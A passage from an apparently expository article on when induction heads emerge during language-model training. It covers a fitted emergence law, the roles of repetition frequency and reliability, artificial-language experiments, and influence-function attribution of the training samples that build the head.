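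To determine when the head appeared, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of this score over training. The emergence point is where the flat first segment meets the second. The slope of the second segment measures how fast the head strengthens afterwards. A change to the training setup can change the emergence point, the slope, or both.

### A law for the emergence point

Each update, or step of gradient descent, uses a batch of $b$ sequences with $N$ tokens each. The team fitted a power law to 35 models that differed in $b$, $N$ and size:

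$$\text{tokens at emergence}=e^{13.26}\,b^{0.63}N^{0.38},\qquad \text{updates at emergence}=\frac{e^{13.26}}{b^{0.37}N^{0.62}}.$$

The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, $16^{0.63}$ is 5.7 and $1024^{0.38}$ is 13.9, so the head should appear after about 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates of 16,384 tokens each.

The finding that induction heads form earlier with longer contexts holds only when training time is measured in updates. Doubling the context length $N$ cuts the number of updates needed for them to form by 35% but raises the number of tokens by 30%. Doubling the batch size cuts updates by 23% and raises tokens by 55%.

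Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This slightly overstates the law's accuracy, because both counts include the tokens per update, which the experimenters chose. In a stricter test on models left out of the fit, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of updates.

The team also repeated six of the settings with three random seeds each. The predictions below come from the rounded formula.

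| Batch | Context | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

Different seeds gave similar results, so the law's larger errors are probably not noise and suggest that the real curve flattens out. At a batch size of 16, increasing the context from 64 to 256 tokens cuts the number of updates by a factor of 3.0 (the law predicts 2.4), from 256 to 1,024 by 2.1 (predicted 2.4), and from 1,024 to 2,048 by only 1.1 (predicted 1.5). The curve also flattens for batch sizes above 128. A single power law is a decent average over this range, but I would not extend it far beyond.

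Model size had no detectable effect on how many updates it took for induction heads to form. Of the 35 models, Aoyama and colleagues trained 29, with 50 to 350 million parameters. The other six, from the public Pythia family, have 70 million to 6.9 billion. When the researchers added size to the fit, its estimated effect was almost exactly zero, but given the uncertainty, a model ten times as large could still need anywhere from 26% fewer updates to 33% more.

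Induction heads sometimes formed earlier in models that ended with a higher loss. With 1 billion training tokens and a context of 1,024, increasing the batch size up to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Increasing it further made them form a little earlier but raised the final loss, probably because it left too few updates.

### What moves the start and what changes the slope

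| Change in training | Emergence point, in updates | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | Earlier | No clear change |
| Longer context | Earlier | Steeper |
| More text with repeated pairs | No clear change | Steeper |

No induction head formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. More than 95% of text chunks that short contain no repeated pair of tokens.

A longer context puts more tokens in each update and more repeats in each sequence. To separate these effects, the team held the context at 64 tokens and selected natural text to vary the share of chunks containing a repeated pair from 30% to 100%. At 30%, no head formed. Above that, more repetition made the score rise faster but did not significantly change when it started to rise. They conclude that the number of tokens per update determines when the rise starts.

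The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on slope. Only seven settings produced an induction head, so a moderate effect on timing could have been missed. Among those seven, more repetition did go with earlier emergence (a rank correlation of −0.64). Selecting chunks by how much they repeat may also change the kind of text, since lists and tables repeat more than narrative does.

The result seems to conflict with the plateau theories, in which repetition makes the circuit form sooner. Part of the difference arises because the plateau experiments measured how long a model took to reach a given accuracy or loss. A model that improves faster reaches that level sooner, even if it starts improving at the same time.

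### Frequency and reliability

Counting chunks with at least one repeat is crude, so the team split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. With $c(w)$ for the number of times token $w$ appears in a sequence of $N$ tokens, and $c(w,v)$ for the number of times $v$ directly follows $w$,

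$$f=\frac1N\sum_w\max(c(w)-1,0),\qquad g=\frac{\sum_{w,v}\max(c(w,v)-1,0)}{\sum_w\max(c(w)-1,0)} .$$

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency $f$ is 0.4. Two pairs, A B and E F, occur twice, so the reliability $g$ is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. In Chan and colleagues' task, burstiness raises both $f$ and $g$, because when an item repeats, its label repeats with it.

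Aoyama and colleagues then generated text in which they could set frequency and reliability separately. They sampled sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000, using the frequencies of token pairs in web text. The first half of each sequence had no repeats, and the second half followed the chosen settings. They trained one model for each of the 60 combinations of ten frequencies, from 0.01 to 0.9, and six reliabilities, from 0.1 to 0.9.

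The grid has a fairly sharp boundary. No head formed at a reliability of 0.1, even when the frequency was 0.9. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed at every reliability except 0.1 and 0.2. A logistic curve fits the best score in each model with a typical error of about 0.14:

$$\text{score}\approx\sigma\!\left(4.30\left[0.472\ln f+1.251\ln g+2.322\right]\right).$$

Setting this to one half gives the fitted boundary:

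$$g=0.156\,f^{-0.378}.$$

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

The formula and the grid differ slightly near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1, the formula puts the boundary at a reliability of 0.37, but the model trained at 0.3 formed a head. The formula gives that model a score of 0.24, compared with 0.03 at a reliability of 0.2 and 0.83 at 0.5. A score of 0.24 is roughly ten times what evenly spread attention would produce in sequences of this length. The boundary marks where a head puts half its attention on the right token, so weaker heads can form below it.

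### Why reliability seems to matter more

In the fit, the coefficient of reliability is more than twice that of frequency. Halving the reliability has the same effect as cutting the frequency to about a sixth.

One reason is that frequency only sets how often copying is possible, while reliability sets how much each copy is worth. Suppose that a model would otherwise give the earlier successor a probability of 1%. If that successor follows 90% of the time, learning to expect it saves about 3.8 nats per repeated token. If it follows 10% of the time, the saving is only 0.14 nats, because the model can afford little confidence. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 then saves 0.38 nats per token on average, and the reverse combination saves 0.13. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

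The procedure for generating the text probably exaggerates the difference. As published, a repeated token is followed by one of its earlier successors with probability $g$. That successor is also a repeated token, so it has the same chance of continuing the copy, and $f$ applies only when the copying stops. At $g=0.9$, one repeat therefore starts a copied stretch about ten tokens long, while at $g=0.1$ the stretch usually ends at once.

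With $f=0.1$ and $g=0.9$, nearly half of the tokens in the second half of a sequence would then be repeats instead of a tenth. Aoyama and colleagues treat this combination as having the same number of repeated pairs as its mirror image, $f=0.9$ and $g=0.1$, but by this reckoning it has more than four times as many. Along the fitted boundary, the intended share of tokens that complete a repeated pair runs from 0.9% to 15%, while the actual share would run only from about 4% to 14%. Much of the boundary could thus reflect a minimum supply of repeated pairs, which rises when most matches are misleading. (These figures are not in the paper, and they assume that the team's code follows the published procedure.)

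### Applying the boundary to real text

In sequences of 64 tokens, the team's web text has an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the formula puts the boundary for forming induction heads at a reliability of 0.30. Models trained on this text with a context of 64 still formed them, after about 20,000 updates.

A likely explanation is that repetition in real text is uneven. The artificial text gives every token the same chance of being followed by the token that followed it earlier, whereas in real text a surname may follow a first name every time and almost anything may follow "the". An induction head can learn from the reliable cases and, if its matching entries differ between tokens, largely ignore the rest. Repetition also varies widely between passages. The standard deviation of reliability across 64-token chunks is 0.09, larger than the average. Aoyama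 and colleagues leave open whether a uniform repetition rate is a sensible model of language.

Reliability also depends on the corpus and tokenizer. The Pile, a mixed collection that includes code and scientific papers, has a reliability of 0.35 at the same length and with the same tokenizer, five times that of the web text. Tokenizers with small vocabularies split more words into pieces, and the pieces of a word tend to repeat in the same order. The team did not train models to test how much these differences affect the induction head.

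### Artificial languages with and without structure

The grid used pair frequencies from real text, so the next experiment asked which features of those frequencies matter. Aoyama and colleagues built nine artificial languages that varied in three ways:

- **Dependence.** In some languages the current token affects which token comes next. In others, the next token has the same probabilities whatever came before.
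- **Categories.** In some languages with dependence, tokens belong to groups whose members have similar successors, much as nouns do.
- **Overall frequencies.** Token frequencies are uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian.

They imposed three levels of repetition on each language.

| Frequency and reliability | Languages in which a head formed, by prefix-matching score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | None |
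| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only the Zipfian language with categories |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | All six with dependence, none of the three without |

Categories and Zipfian frequencies therefore made a difference only near the boundary. The effect is in the same direction as the benefit of Zipfian data in other experiments, but only one cell of the table shows it.

The failure without dependence between tokens is surprising, since copying would predict the repeated stretches very well. The researchers suggest that a model may not learn to use earlier tokens if they carry no information about the next one. But once the researchers imposed repetition, earlier tokens did carry information, so the tokens in the training sequences were no longer independent. The result also depends on the measure. At the highest repetition, models trained on the independent languages had heads that raised the logit of the correct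 token, and the models often completed repeated sequences correctly.

These models evidently learned to copy in a way that the prefix-matching score misses. Several heads might share the attention so that none scores highly alone, though the team has not established the mechanism. The independent languages were also much less predictable than the others, with 9.5 to 13.3 bits of uncertainty per token compared with about 6.2 to 6.5, so predictability changed along with dependence. The safest conclusion is that dependence affects which kind of copying circuit forms.

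### Longer contexts in text and in recall tasks

In recall tasks, adding pairs to the context lengthens the plateau, roughly with the square of the number of pairs or faster. In web text, a longer context brings the head forward, at least in updates. Aoyama and colleagues reconcile the two by separating three effects of a longer context:

- Each update covers more tokens.
- Each sequence contains more repeated pairs.
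- The token to copy has more competitors and may be farther away.

A recall task isolates the third effect because each sequence ends in one question, so extra pairs add distractors but no questions. A language model predicts every token, so a longer sequence also gives it more predictions to learn from, and copying helps with a larger share of them. In the team's web text, about 1.2% of tokens complete a repeated pair in sequences of 64 tokens (less than one per sequence), compared with 6.3% in sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 65 per sequence).

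The first two effects should weaken as contexts grow, because extra tokens in a batch eventually add little to the quality of an update and repetition rises more slowly at long lengths. Distractors might then outweigh them. With a batch size of 128, the team saw signs that the emergence point moved later again at their longest contexts, which went up to 4,096 tokens. They don't know whether this reversal is systematic or whether distractors cause it. The shrinking gains at a batch size of 16 are consistent with the distractor explanation, but the weakening of the first two effects could also explain them.

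### Which training samples build the head

These experiments change the statistics of a whole data set. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead looked for the individual training samples that contribute most to an induction head. They used an influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one sample $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z)=-\nabla\mathcal L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla Q .$$

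Here $\mathcal L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $Q$ measures how much the chosen head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss and corrects for directions in which the weights move easily. The team calculated these only for the weights of that head. A positive score means training on the sample should strengthen the head.

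One study estimated how much each of about a million training samples influenced the formation of an induction head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The samples came from the period in which the head forms. To test the estimates, the researchers retrained the models with the same seeds and data order, but either ignored or duplicated roughly the top tenth of the samples. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form earlier. Ignoring or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The models ended up with similar induction scores whether the selected samples were ignored or duplicated, so these samples mainly affected how quickly the head formed.

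The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML files of colour settings, program code, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of the samples with positive scores accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Adding the selected samples helped more than adding others that matched them in repeated pairs and triples, entropy and type of source, so frequency and reliability do not fully explain what makes a sample useful.

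### Steady pressure and an abrupt change

Chen and colleagues found no sudden change in the training data to match the sudden change in the model. When they divided training into intervals of 100 steps, the influential samples and their scores were spread evenly over the whole period, including the steep rise.

They tested this further in the 14-million-parameter model by replacing the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training. The replacements worked about equally well whichever stage they came from, and clearly better than random samples. The head continued to strengthen even when the team ignored a random 95% of the samples.

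They conclude that the head builds up steadily as training tokens accumulate, and that the visible jump comes once there have been enough tokens. The even spread of useful samples is by itself only modest evidence for this, because training data are usually shuffled, which should spread those samples evenly whatever the mechanism. The experiments do rule out one special batch as the trigger. The nested-logit formula shows how a steady build-up could produce a sudden jump, since its loss falls abruptly although its data never change.

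The survival of the head with 95% of samples ignored also fits the emergence law. It leaves about 51 sequences in a batch of 1,024, and by the law a batch 20 times smaller needs only about three times as many updates. (This comparison is in neither paper.)

Model size probably affects when the induction head forms in models below 50 million parameters, the smallest size in the evidence for the law. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. For such batches, the law predicts that the head will form after about 390 updates at any model size. In the 160-million-parameter model, it formed within the first 800 updates, but in the 14-million-parameter model the steep rise ran from about 1,200 to 2,000. The two teams date emergence differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the smaller model took about three times as long as predicted.

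The same interventions changed in-context learning. Ignoring the influential samples reduced how much the models benefited from a longer context, and duplicating them increased it. This is stronger evidence of a link between induction heads and in-context learning than a coincidence in timing, but the team acknowledges that repetitive samples might also improve the use of context through other heads.

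Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract about 900 patterns from the influential samples and write programs that generate new text from those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. In the smallest model, 12,500 or 25,000 generated samples helped more than the same number of influential natural ones, but at 100,000 the natural samples helped more. The team attributes the reversal to the limited variety of the generated patterns.
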